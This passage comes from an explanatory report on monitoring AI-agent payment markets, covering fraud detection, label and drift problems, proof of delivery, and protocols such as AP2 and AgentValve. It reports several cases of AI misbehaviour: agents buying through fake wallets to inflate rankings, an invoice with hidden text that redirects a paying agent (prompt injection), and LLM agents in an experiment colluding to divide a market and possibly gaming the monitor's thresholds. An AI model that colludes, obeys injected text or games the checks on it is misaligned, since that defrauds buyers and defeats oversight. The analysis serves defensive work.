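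Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think existing law can deal with much of this. They argue that courts infer intent, and sometimes impute it to a company, to assign blame and manage risk, and that legal intent has never been simply a record of what someone was thinking. Courts could attribute an agent's conduct to its human principals, much as they hold employers responsible for employees. The law firm Jones Walker notes in its summary of the paper that these principals could include developers, integrators and users as well as whoever deployed the agent. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) see a larger gap in existing law because the traditional tests assume a human mind and a human act. They propose a new legal fiction called "operational agency".

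Attributing the fifty purchases to Dana would make her responsible for them, but it wouldn't prove that she knew about them. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, doesn't let people who built, changed or used an AI system defend themselves by blaming the AI, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. But barring that defense doesn't prove knowledge, which a criminal charge may require.

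### From a pattern to an accusation

Address T, from the earlier example, funded 300 addresses that all bought from a seller at address H. Suppose that H then returned the money to T, and that H's owner has also sold a token to investors. An analyst who accuses the owner of defrauding the investors relies on seven premises.

| Premise | Can payments establish it? |
|---|---|
| 1. T funded the 300 addresses, they paid H, and H paid T | Yes |
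| 2. Honest businesses rarely produce this pattern | No. Payments show how common the pattern is, but not how often an honest business is behind it |
| 3. One principal is behind T, H and the 300 addresses | In part. They share a source of money, but a wallet company's customers do too |
| 4. The purchases met no real demand | No. Customers may have paid by card and received a service |
| 5. H's owner presented the purchases to investors as independent sales | No |
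| 6. Investors stood to lose money | In part. The ledger may record their token purchases |
| 7. H's owner knew that the sales weren't independent and intended to deceive | No |

The accusation is true only if premises 3 to 7 all hold. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. So an accusation can be more likely false than true even when every step in it is likely.

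An accusation of laundering depends on a different premise, that the money came from a crime. Payment records can provide evidence of this if the money can be traced back to a known theft.

A monitor doesn't need to prove all this before raising an alarm. Banks report suspicions, and investigators look for the rest of the evidence. But investigators have limited time, so the share of alarms that are correct matters.

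### Rare crimes and false alarms

In one of AMLworld's large simulated datasets, 1 payment in 807 is laundering. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the laundering payments and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. Out of 807,000 payments, 1,000 are laundering and 806,000 are legitimate. The detector correctly flags 900 and wrongly flags 8,060, so about 10% of the payments it flags are laundering.

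In general, if *p* is the share of payments that are illicit, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of honest payments that the detector wrongly flags,

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

In Altman and colleagues' counterpart dataset with less laundering, 1 payment in 1,750 is laundering. The same detector would raise 17,490 false alarms there for every 900 correct ones, a precision of about 5%. For half its alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,900 honest payments.

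An alarm with 5% precision is still useful. A payment it flags is about 86 times as likely to be laundering as one picked at random, so it may deserve a few minutes of an investigator's time. Automatically blocking every flagged payment would be much harder to justify, because it would stop about 19 honest payments for each laundering payment.

### When the suspicious pattern is the usual one

Suspicious patterns are common among agents. In the x402 census, about 85% of settlements were self-payments or payments within a linked cluster. If a monitor flagged them all, its precision would depend mostly on which payments counted as wrongdoing.

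| Definition of a wrong payment | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| Any self-payment or payment within a linked cluster | 100% |
| A payment in the fictitious tier | 25% |
| A payment meant to deceive someone | Unknown |

The law defines money laundering, though investigators may disagree about whether a particular transfer qualifies. Nobody has settled which kinds of circular payment are acceptable among agents. A developer may pay itself to test a server, a new seller may give its first customers money to spend, and a gateway may record its customers' card purchases as stablecoin payments. These payments may be harmless unless someone presents their total as independent demand.

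The assumption that a detector wrongly flags only 1% of honest customers also fails for AI agents. Suppose 300 of 1,000 agents take part in deception and the detector catches 270 of them. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the 700 honest agents, it would raise seven false alarms and its precision would be 97%. But honest agents often have a common funder, fixed prices and regular timing. If the detector flagged 60% of the honest agents because of these traits, it would raise 420 false alarms and its precision would be 39%, even though deception is far more common in this example than laundering is among bank payments.

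### Late and missing labels

Measuring either error rate requires knowing which agents were dishonest. Even banks struggle to get this kind of information. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports that confirmation of fraud usually comes 30 to 180 days after the decision about a payment. The three self-paying x402 wallets of November 2025 ran for about two weeks, so a detector that needed even 30 days to receive its first labels would have received them after the wallets had stopped.

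Some labels are missing or wrong. Östman and colleagues point out that a transaction a bank reports to the authorities isn't necessarily laundering, and that the bank rarely learns of a conviction promptly, if at all. Their simulator can reproduce another common error, in which an honest account is labelled suspicious because it dealt with a launderer. A detector trained on such labels may learn to flag honest accounts because of whom they dealt with.

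The shortage of labels may now matter more than the design of the detector. *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale, with Label-Free Transfer to New Chains* (2026), which describes a commercial screening system for five Ethereum-type blockchains, calls label sparsity "the binding constraint, not model capacity". One response is to train a detector on one chain and apply it to another that has no labels. For x402, the detector would be trained on labels for crimes such as theft and phishing, which may not resemble a seller buying from itself.

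### Learning the sender instead of the pattern

A detector can also learn the wrong pattern from its labels. The blockchain-tracing firm Elliptic has released several labelled Bitcoin datasets that researchers use as standard tests. One of them, Elliptic2, contains 121,810 small groups of connected wallets. A group is labelled suspicious if money passed through it from an illicit source to a legitimate service, and legitimate if both the source and the service were legitimate. The label therefore depends on who sent the money.

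*Who Sent It or How It Moved?* (Uddin, 2026) tested whether detectors had learned anything else. It measured average precision, which combines precision and recall across all alarm thresholds. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 2–3% here, the share of cases that are suspicious.

| Information the detector used | Test senders could also appear in training | Most illicit test senders were new |
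|---|---|---|
| A simple lookup of the senders' records | 95.4% | 41.3% |
| Everything | 97.5% | 74.6% |
| Everything except the senders | 61.9% | 18.6% |

The lookup almost matched the full detector, even though it checked only how often each sender had appeared with suspicious groups before and ignored how the money moved. Without information about the senders, the detector scored 18.6% when most of the illicit sources were new, about six times better than guessing. The pattern of payments therefore carried some information about unfamiliar launderers, but not much.

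Uddin didn't find the same problem in Elliptic++, a related dataset in which the senders are single addresses that seldom recur. There, the score fell only from 98.6% to 89.2% when the senders were new. So depending on the dataset, a high score may mean that the detector recognises payment patterns or that it recognises past offenders. This matters for x402 because an operator can create a new address for free and start again as an unfamiliar sender.

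### Accuracy on later data

A monitor learns from past payments and has to classify future ones. Researchers can test this with the original Elliptic dataset, which divides 203,769 Bitcoin transactions from 2016 and 2017 into 49 periods of about two weeks. They usually train a detector on the first 34 periods and test it on later ones. Three studies from 2026 found large drops in accuracy.

| Study | What the detector classified | Measure | Easier test | Later data |
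|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khaleghpour and McKinney | Transactions | Average precision | 92.5% | 53.7% |
| Uddin | Transactions | Average precision | 98.6% | 80.8% |
| Liang and colleagues | Addresses | F1 | 84.6% | 29.1% |

In Khaleghpour and McKinney's *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), the easier test used the seven periods right after training, which the researchers had also used to tune the detector. The harder test used the next eight periods. Uddin's easier test mixed all periods at random.

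*Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen, 2026) reports the largest drop. The study covers 265,352 addresses and uses 55 features, such as amounts, fees, the time between payments and the number of repeat counterparties. In the dataset's original test, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had an F1 of 84.6%. But the test addresses came from the same periods as the training addresses, and some features included payments made after the training period.

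Liang and colleagues recomputed the features without that later information. They trained the detector on addresses first seen by 18 March 2017 and tested it on those first seen between 31 March and 2 October. It had 41% precision, 23% recall and an average F1 of 29.1%. A much simpler statistical model did about as well. Illicit addresses made up 5.4% of the total in the earlier period and 5.3% in the later one, so a change in how common they were didn't cause the drop.

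That finding helps explain a puzzling result in Maganti (2026), *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*. Every detector in that study failed after period 42, when an illegal online marketplace shut down. Maganti attributes the failure to a drop in the illicit share of labelled transactions, from 11.1% to 1.8% in one period. Yet by the last period the share was back at 11.8%, and a graph neural network still had an F1 of only 2.7%. The illicit payments themselves had probably changed, as one would expect after a large market closed.

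A detector's precision also falls when crime becomes rarer, even if the detector is just as good at telling illicit payments from honest ones. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026) reports that the illicit share in the Elliptic data fell from 14.3% in early periods to 5.3% in later ones. If a detector caught 90% of illicit payments and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones throughout, that drop would reduce its precision from 94% to 83%.

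Graph methods also helped less in these tests than in the AMLworld simulations. Maganti found that a random forest using Elliptic's supplied features had an F1 of 82.1% on the later periods, while the best graph neural network reached 68.9%. Khaleghpour and McKinney used graph features alone and got an average precision of 4.9%, barely above the 4.6% expected from guessing. The comparison is weaker evidence against graphs than it appears, because 71 of the 165 supplied features already summarise neighbouring transactions. Many of the supplied features also contain information from after the test period, as Liang and colleagues explain, so the 82.1% is probably too high.

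x402 has changed even faster than this. The three self-paying wallets made about 42% of all settlements in November 2025. All other self-payments in the 280-day census of Ling and colleagues add up to only about 426,000. A detector trained in November would have learned that fake activity mostly consists of wallets paying themselves. In December it would have found almost none, while payments within the lnpay and t54 clusters were growing rapidly.

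### Once operators know the test

Criminal payments in the Elliptic data may have changed for reasons unrelated to any detector. Operators can also change their behaviour deliberately once they know what a monitor looks for.

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) found that worst-case tampering by an adversary with full knowledge of the detector lowered its average precision on AMLworld data by up to a fifth. Training the detector on tampered examples greatly reduced this drop. Other defences come with a mathematical guarantee. In a laundering simulation, *AuditVotes* (2025) increased the share of accounts that a detector classified correctly and provably would continue to after a limited number of changes to the graph.

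Real launderers may be less well informed. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) searched real payment data for signs that launderers knew the thresholds that trigger alerts, and found none. In simulations, the method could detect such behaviour when it affected as few as 0.1–0.5% of transactions. But the result depends on untested assumptions about how launderers would use the knowledge. Banks also keep their thresholds secret, whereas the rules of the x402 census are public.

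Operators also have reason to raise any measure that brings them rewards, even if they aren't trying to avoid detection. Ling and colleagues call the number of settlements a Goodhart metric, after the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people are rewarded for increasing it. Other counts have the same weakness. Two payment addresses accounted for 77% of the Base services in Coinbase's catalogue but had earned only about $2,234 between them. The six catalogue sellers that took in more than $100,000 each advertised at most 58 services. Ranking sellers by number of services would therefore reward different sellers than ranking them by revenue, and neither ranking would show which had real customers.

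### Signals that cost money to fake

A signal is more reliable if it is hard to fake. An operator can create addresses for free and schedule payments for any time of day. Software can also easily build a long history. In the census, payers in the fictitious tier were active for a median of 220 days, compared with 16 days for customers of advertised services.

Fees make each fake payment cost something. If every settlement had carried a $0.001 fee that the operator couldn't recover, the 31.6 million payments in the lnpay cluster would have cost about $31,600 in fees, over four times the $6,917 that didn't return to its funder. The same fee would double what an honest buyer pays for a $0.001 weather reading, so it would also discourage some of the very small purchases that x402 was designed for.

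A signal is more expensive to fake if it requires money to leave the operator permanently. The census moves a cluster out of the fictitious tier if even a cent leaves it. This rule helps avoid false accusations but is weak evidence that sales are real. A monitor could instead measure what share of a seller's revenue reaches independent parties. If a ranking counted only sellers that passed on at least half, a cluster with lnpay's $415,765 in payments would have to give up about $208,000 to qualify. The ranking might also exclude an honest seller with low costs, because its owner keeps most of the revenue.

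An operator who secretly owned the receiving address would lose only fees, so the cost of faking this signal depends on how well the monitor can identify the person or firm that ends up with the money.

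## Evidence from outside the payment graph

Someone usually has the facts that a payment graph lacks. If lnpay's 337 wallets belong to real customers, some company has a record of what each customer paid. A seller's server can log what it sent to each buyer, and an agent's software can keep the instructions its principal gave. But these records belong to different companies, which generally have no reason to publish them. Newer payment methods are also moving some payments off the ledger.

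### Many payments, two transactions

An x402 purchase normally leaves its own settlement on the blockchain. MPP, the Machine Payments Protocol that the blockchain company Tempo created with Stripe, also offers sessions, in which an agent can make thousands of payments with two transactions. MPP's *Sessions* describes how they work:

1. The agent deposits money, say $10, in a reserve on the blockchain.
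2. With each purchase, the agent signs a voucher for the total it has spent so far. After three purchases at $0.001 each, the latest voucher is for $0.003.
3. The seller's server checks the signature, confirms that the total has risen and delivers the item. Nothing reaches the blockchain.
4. The server submits the highest voucher. The reserve pays the seller that amount and, when the session closes, returns the rest to the agent.

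In the documentation's example, using a language model costs $0.000025 per token, a fragment of a word. A $10 deposit would buy 400,000 tokens, but the ledger might contain only the deposit and the final payment.

An analyst could still see how much money passed from buyer to seller and whether the seller returned it to the buyer's funder, so tests for value closure would still work. Tests based on timing would not work, because the server chooses whether to settle after a certain amount, number of units or length of time. A daily rhythm on the ledger might reflect only the server's settlement schedule.

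Sessions also hide prices. A payment of $4 could be for 1,000 forecasts at $0.004 or 800 at $0.005, so an analyst couldn't tell whether Nimbus had matched a price cut by Stratus. The server needs only the latest voucher to collect its money, so a list of individual purchases exists only if the buyer or seller keeps one.

Tempo's *MPP Sessions* gives the example of a coordinating agent that hires others to search, summarise and check facts, with a separate session for each agent hired. The graph would still show who hired whom, but not how many tasks each agent did. Stellar, another blockchain, supports the same kind of session. MPP payments can also go by card, using a specification from Visa, or over other networks, so blockchain data cover only part of MPP's activity, as CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* points out.

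In *A402*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a system that can hide who paid whom. In its private mode, buyers deposit money in a shared vault, which pays the sellers and posts only combined balances to the blockchain. The vault runs inside a trusted execution environment, hardware designed to stop even the machine's operator from reading or changing the program's data. If a seller sent payments from 300 fake customers through the vault, the deposits would mix with everyone else's, and nothing on the blockchain would link those customers to the seller.

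Li and colleagues count x402's public record as a flaw because it exposes business relationships. In their threat model, anyone who tries to reconstruct those relationships from the blockchain is an adversary, including an analyst looking for fraud as well as a competitor looking for a firm's suppliers.

### Proof of delivery

An optional x402 extension adds some of the evidence of delivery that the ledger lacks. The seller's server signs an offer when it quotes a price and a receipt when it returns a successful response (x402, *Signed Offers & Receipts*).

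| | Signed offer | Signed receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Web address of the service, price, payment address, expiry time | Web address of the service, buyer's address, time |
| Who can keep it | Anyone who asked for a price | The buyer |
| Suspicion it helps with | Collusion | Non-delivery |

The signed offers could be more useful than the documentation suggests. An agent that asks four sellers for a price would have four signed quotes, including the three it rejected. An investigator who collected such quotes from many buyers could check whether competing sellers took turns quoting high prices.

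Receipts are weaker evidence because the seller writes them. The seller's software signs one automatically after a paid request succeeds, and the receipt contains no copy or fingerprint of what the buyer received. A seller could therefore issue a valid receipt for an empty page, or generate thousands of receipts by buying from itself. To protect privacy, receipts also omit the blockchain transaction's identifier by default, which makes them harder to match to payments.

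A402 is stricter because the seller can collect the money only if the service runs correctly and the buyer gets the result. The seller receives a signature that is locked until someone supplies a secret, and the seller's trusted hardware ties that secret to the completed work. Unlocking the signature to collect the payment reveals the secret. This protects the buyer only if the hardware is secure, and Li and colleagues do not analyze attacks that exploit leaks from the hardware. Requiring sellers to use suitable hardware would also make the market less open.

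Even perfect proof of delivery wouldn't expose every fake customer. A seller could deliver real forecasts to its own wallets and discard them. This would cost more than sending nothing, but maybe only a fraction of a cent per forecast. A pyramid scheme could also deliver exactly what it sold if the product were the right to recruit others.

### Records of what the principal authorised

A signed instruction from a principal could help establish intent. AP2, Google's protocol for agents' purchases, produces such records. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports that Google donated AP2 in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets authentication standards. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, argues that fraud checks and disputes need evidence of what the user authorised and whether the agent stayed within those limits.

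AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines checkout mandates, which cover what an agent may buy, and payment mandates, which cover how it may pay. If Dana wants an agent to buy a data subscription for up to $50, she signs open mandates with those limits. The agent finds a subscription and signs closed mandates for that purchase. The seller and the payment firms check that the closed mandates fit Dana's limits, then issue signed receipts.

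Suppose Dana sells a price feed and her agent bought it through fifty wallets. Mandates from Dana for those purchases would be strong evidence that she knew about them. Without mandates, the agent might have acted on its own, or Dana might have avoided leaving a record. As the seller, she would be the one checking her agent's mandates, so she could accept the purchases without any. An instruction such as "improve my ranking" would be in her conversation with the agent, not in a mandate.

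No single company needs to hold the whole record. The shopping agent and the seller can supply the checkout mandate, while the shopping agent and the payment firms can supply the payment mandate. To protect privacy, the agent must disclose only the limits relevant to each check. The specification has no rules on how long anyone must keep these records or how an investigator would obtain them.

AP2 is also poorly suited to small, repeated purchases between agents. It forbids an agent from using one open mandate to approve several different purchases, so the port's agent, which buys a wind reading every minute, would apparently need 1,440 mandates a day. The specification also doesn't cover delegation between agents. In the earlier translation job, AP2 could record what the client authorised the first agent to buy, but it has no rules for passing that authority to the other 120. Support for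 digital currencies is still only planned.

### Verified owners and "know your agent"

To recognise self-dealing, an investigator needs to know who owns each address. Zhang and colleagues distinguish authentication, which checks the key, from identity proofing, which establishes who the person or firm is. They cite Skyfire, a payment company whose "know your agent" system links agents' identities and credentials to the services they offer.

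A registry of verified owners could show whether one firm controlled address T, the seller at H and the 300 customers between them. It would also help count independent competitors, as known ownership links did for the firms that bid to build Ethereum's blocks. But it couldn't show whether two verified firms had agreed on prices. Owners could also evade it by paying other people to register in their place, much as money launderers recruit mules.

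Because the ledger is permanent, anyone who obtained the registry could attach names to years of past payments. The registry could reduce this privacy risk by revealing only whether two addresses have the same owner. It would still exclude developers who can't or won't identify themselves, and so would end the open entry that public blockchains allow.

Companies began testing narrower checks in 2026. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) reported on two pilots in November. In the first, which already handles live payments, AI agents pay invoices the buyer has approved. Billtrust, which works for suppliers, uses a Visa protocol to authenticate the buyer's agent, and BILL, a financial software company, completes the payment.

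The second pilot involves Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan's payments business, and the South Korean card company Hyundai Card. A Hyundai Card agent managed the euros in a blockchain account in Frankfurt and could request currency trades. Before each trade, a Kinexys agent checked the other agent's identity and authority and compared the request with a mandate signed by Hyundai Card. The Kinexys agent could then make the trade, refuse it or refer it to a person.

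These checks can establish which firm an agent represents and what it may do. They could also reduce false alarms. Daly quotes a payments executive who points out that a purchase from a cloud server at 3 a.m. looks suspicious to current fraud systems but is routine for an agent. However, both pilots involve established companies that already know each other, so they don't test whether the checks would work among thousands of strangers. The report also gives no results on how much fraud the checks caught.

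### Who could monitor

Several kinds of organisation could combine the public ledger with records of their own.

| Monitor | What it can add to the ledger | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | Payments it rejected, and the terms it checked | Refuse to post a payment | Sellers can use another facilitator or post payments themselves |
| Stablecoin issuer | Names of customers who buy or redeem coins directly | Freeze an address, if the token allows it | Most users get their coins from someone else |
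| Wallet company | Customers' names and the source of their money | Limit or close an account | It sees only its own customers, and it may be running the false crowd |
| Registry | Claimed owners, payment addresses and reviews | Label or remove an agent | Agents can trade without registering |
| Regulator | Records it can order companies to produce | Fine or prosecute | Its powers stop at the border |

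The wallet company's card records could best show whether a group of addresses belongs to real customers. A facilitator could act fastest because it handles payments before they become irreversible.

The law requires only some of these organisations to monitor payments, and mainly for money laundering. Zhang and colleagues note that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards, expects firms that handle virtual assets to have controls against laundering. Countries apply those standards through their own laws. In the United States, 2019 guidance from the Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, treats companies that control customers' cryptocurrency as money transmitters, which must keep anti-laundering programmes and report suspicious transactions. Firms that only supply wallet software are generally not money transmitters.

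The GENIUS Act, which the United States passed in July 2025, gives stablecoin issuers similar duties and takes effect by January 2027 at the latest. The position of facilitators is less clear because they submit payments but can't redirect the money. A registry doesn't handle payments at all. None of these duties requires a firm to check whether two sellers are fixing prices.

Rules about who bears a loss also affect who has a reason to monitor. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (December 2026) considers a small British business whose agent pays invoices. A fraudster hides text in an invoice telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent does so. British banks must refund unauthorised payments, but a bank could argue that the business authorised this one by giving the agent permission to pay.

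Since October 2024, British rules have also required refunds for some payments that customers authorised because someone deceived them. RUSI says it is unclear whether these rules apply when the fraudster deceives software rather than the customer. If neither route leads to a refund, the business bears the loss and the bank has less reason to develop better checks.

### AgentValve: limiting losses

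If detecting fraud is too difficult, a market could limit how much a fraudster can take. *AgentValve*, a protocol proposed in October 2026, does this with a second graph whose edges represent trust rather than payments. Each edge has a capacity, the amount of money that one agent is willing to risk on another. A buyer can pay a seller only if paths of trust between them have enough spare capacity. The payment then reserves that capacity until the buyer gives feedback.

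Suppose that A and C are honest and B is a fraudster with four false identities. Only two edges lead from the honest agents into B's group, each with a capacity of 10. If amounts are in dollars, honest agents can have at most

10 + 10 = $20

at risk at once. If one buyer pays B's first identity $10 and another pays the second $10, both edges are full and the contract rejects any further payment into the group. B can create thousands more identities and give the edges between them a capacity of 1,000, but every payment from an honest agent must still cross one of the two full edges.

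The buyer's feedback determines what happens next. The table starts with the limit of $20 and shows the effect of a single $10 payment.

| Feedback | What happens to the trust | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | The reserved $10 of capacity disappears | $10 |
| Neutral, or none before the deadline | The reserved capacity becomes available again | $20 |
| Positive | The capacity becomes available again, and the buyer trusts the seller with another $10 | $30 |

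*AgentValve* acknowledges that the limit therefore caps losses at any one moment, not total losses over time. B could provide good service until the limit reached $1,000 and then start cheating. If buyers didn't notice bad service before the deadline, B could take the same $20 repeatedly.

The protocol also assumes that a set of starting agents, called TrustRoots, which supply the first trust in the network, are honest. A new seller can buy trust from a TrustRoot for a non-refundable fee of the same amount, such as $20 for $20 of trust. New buyers can make their first purchase through a TrustRoot without any earlier trust, so a dishonest TrustRoot could direct them to fraudsters. Someone has to choose the TrustRoots, so an otherwise open market has a small group of gatekeepers.

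The researchers built a trust graph of 1,055 agents from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They marked five groups as fraudulent and added up to 10,000 false identities to each, and the limit stayed the same every time. Under two simpler rules, which based trust on the number or value of good reviews, the amount at risk grew 10,000-fold. The size of this difference is partly a result of how the researchers set those rules, which allowed the same amount for every new identity. Their proof that identities inside the fraudulent group can't raise the limit is stronger evidence.

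The protocol also blocks honest trade. On the Ethereum-based graph, 44% of test payments were impossible because there wasn't enough trust between buyer and seller. Only 50% went through even with the loosest settings shown, which allowed up to eight paths of ten edges each. Nearly all payments succeeded in denser simulated networks with similar settings, but a market would have to grow that dense first.

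Approving a payment between two agents linked by a direct trust edge costs about $0.04–$0.21 on Ethereum, and positive feedback adds about $0.015–$0.075. CryptoSlate put the average x402 payment in May 2026 at $0.52, so approval alone would add 8–40% to the cost of an average payment. Ramji and colleagues found a median payment of one cent, and approving a payment of that size would cost 4 to 21 times the payment itself. Fees would be much lower on Base, where posting a review costs about a twentieth of what it does on Ethereum.

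The researchers didn't test AgentValve against collusion or pyramids, so its effect on them can only be inferred. It probably wouldn't stop collusion, because Nimbus and Stratus deliver good forecasts, and satisfied buyers would give positive feedback even if both firms overcharged. It might even protect the two firms from a cheaper newcomer, which would start with little trust.

A pyramid scheme would probably still grow, but more slowly. The limit would restrict how much members could pay in at once, but early members who made money would give positive feedback, which would raise the limit. Later members might not complain until recruitment stopped, and by then most of their feedback deadlines would have passed. A seller could still pay itself as often as it liked, but those payments wouldn't earn it any trust from honest buyers.

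### Published rules and fines

Another approach is to make misconduct unprofitable. In January 2026, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues) tested this in a simulated market where two AI agents ran competing firms that sold the same two products. In each round, each firm decided how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. In earlier research with a similar market, agents had divided the products, with each firm dominating one.

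The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the agents simply maximised profit. In the second, their instructions also included a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program monitored the market and enforced published penalties:

1. It checked each firm's output for signs of coordination, such as matching changes or one firm dominating a product.
2. If the signs persisted, it moved the firm from good standing to a warning, then to a fine and finally to a temporary suspension.
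3. Fines rose from 35% to 75% and then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200.
4. A firm could return to good standing when its behaviour improved.

The penalties work if they cost more than collusion earns. Let *p* be the chance that the program catches the firm, *S* the expected penalty if it does, and Δπ the extra profit from colluding for a round. Collusion doesn't pay if

*p* × *S* ≥ Δπ

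If colluding earned an extra $100 and the program caught it half the time, the penalty would have to be at least $200.

The researchers ran each arrangement 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings. They scored each run from 0 to 4 according to how far the firms had divided the market compared with ordinary competition.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
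|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with the most severe score | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini's average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with it. Enforcement lowered the average score in all six pairings. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions.

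The experiment provides good evidence that penalties changed the agents' behaviour, but weaker evidence that they ended collusion. The program penalised firms for dividing the market, and the researchers scored the results with the same kind of measures, so the agents may have learned to avoid the measured signs while keeping prices high in other ways. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that agents could game fixed thresholds. Unlike Tran and Yu, they didn't force one firm to break the arrangement, so it is unclear whether threats of punishment had sustained it.

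Applying these rules on a public blockchain would be harder. The simulated program had data on how much each firm produced and on the number of competitors, which was two. On x402, it would first have to identify which sellers offered the same service and who owned them. A suspended seller could return with a new address. The simulation also deducted fines directly from profits, whereas a real marketplace can't take money from a seller's address without the private key. To collect fines, it would need to hold a deposit from each seller or know whom to sue.
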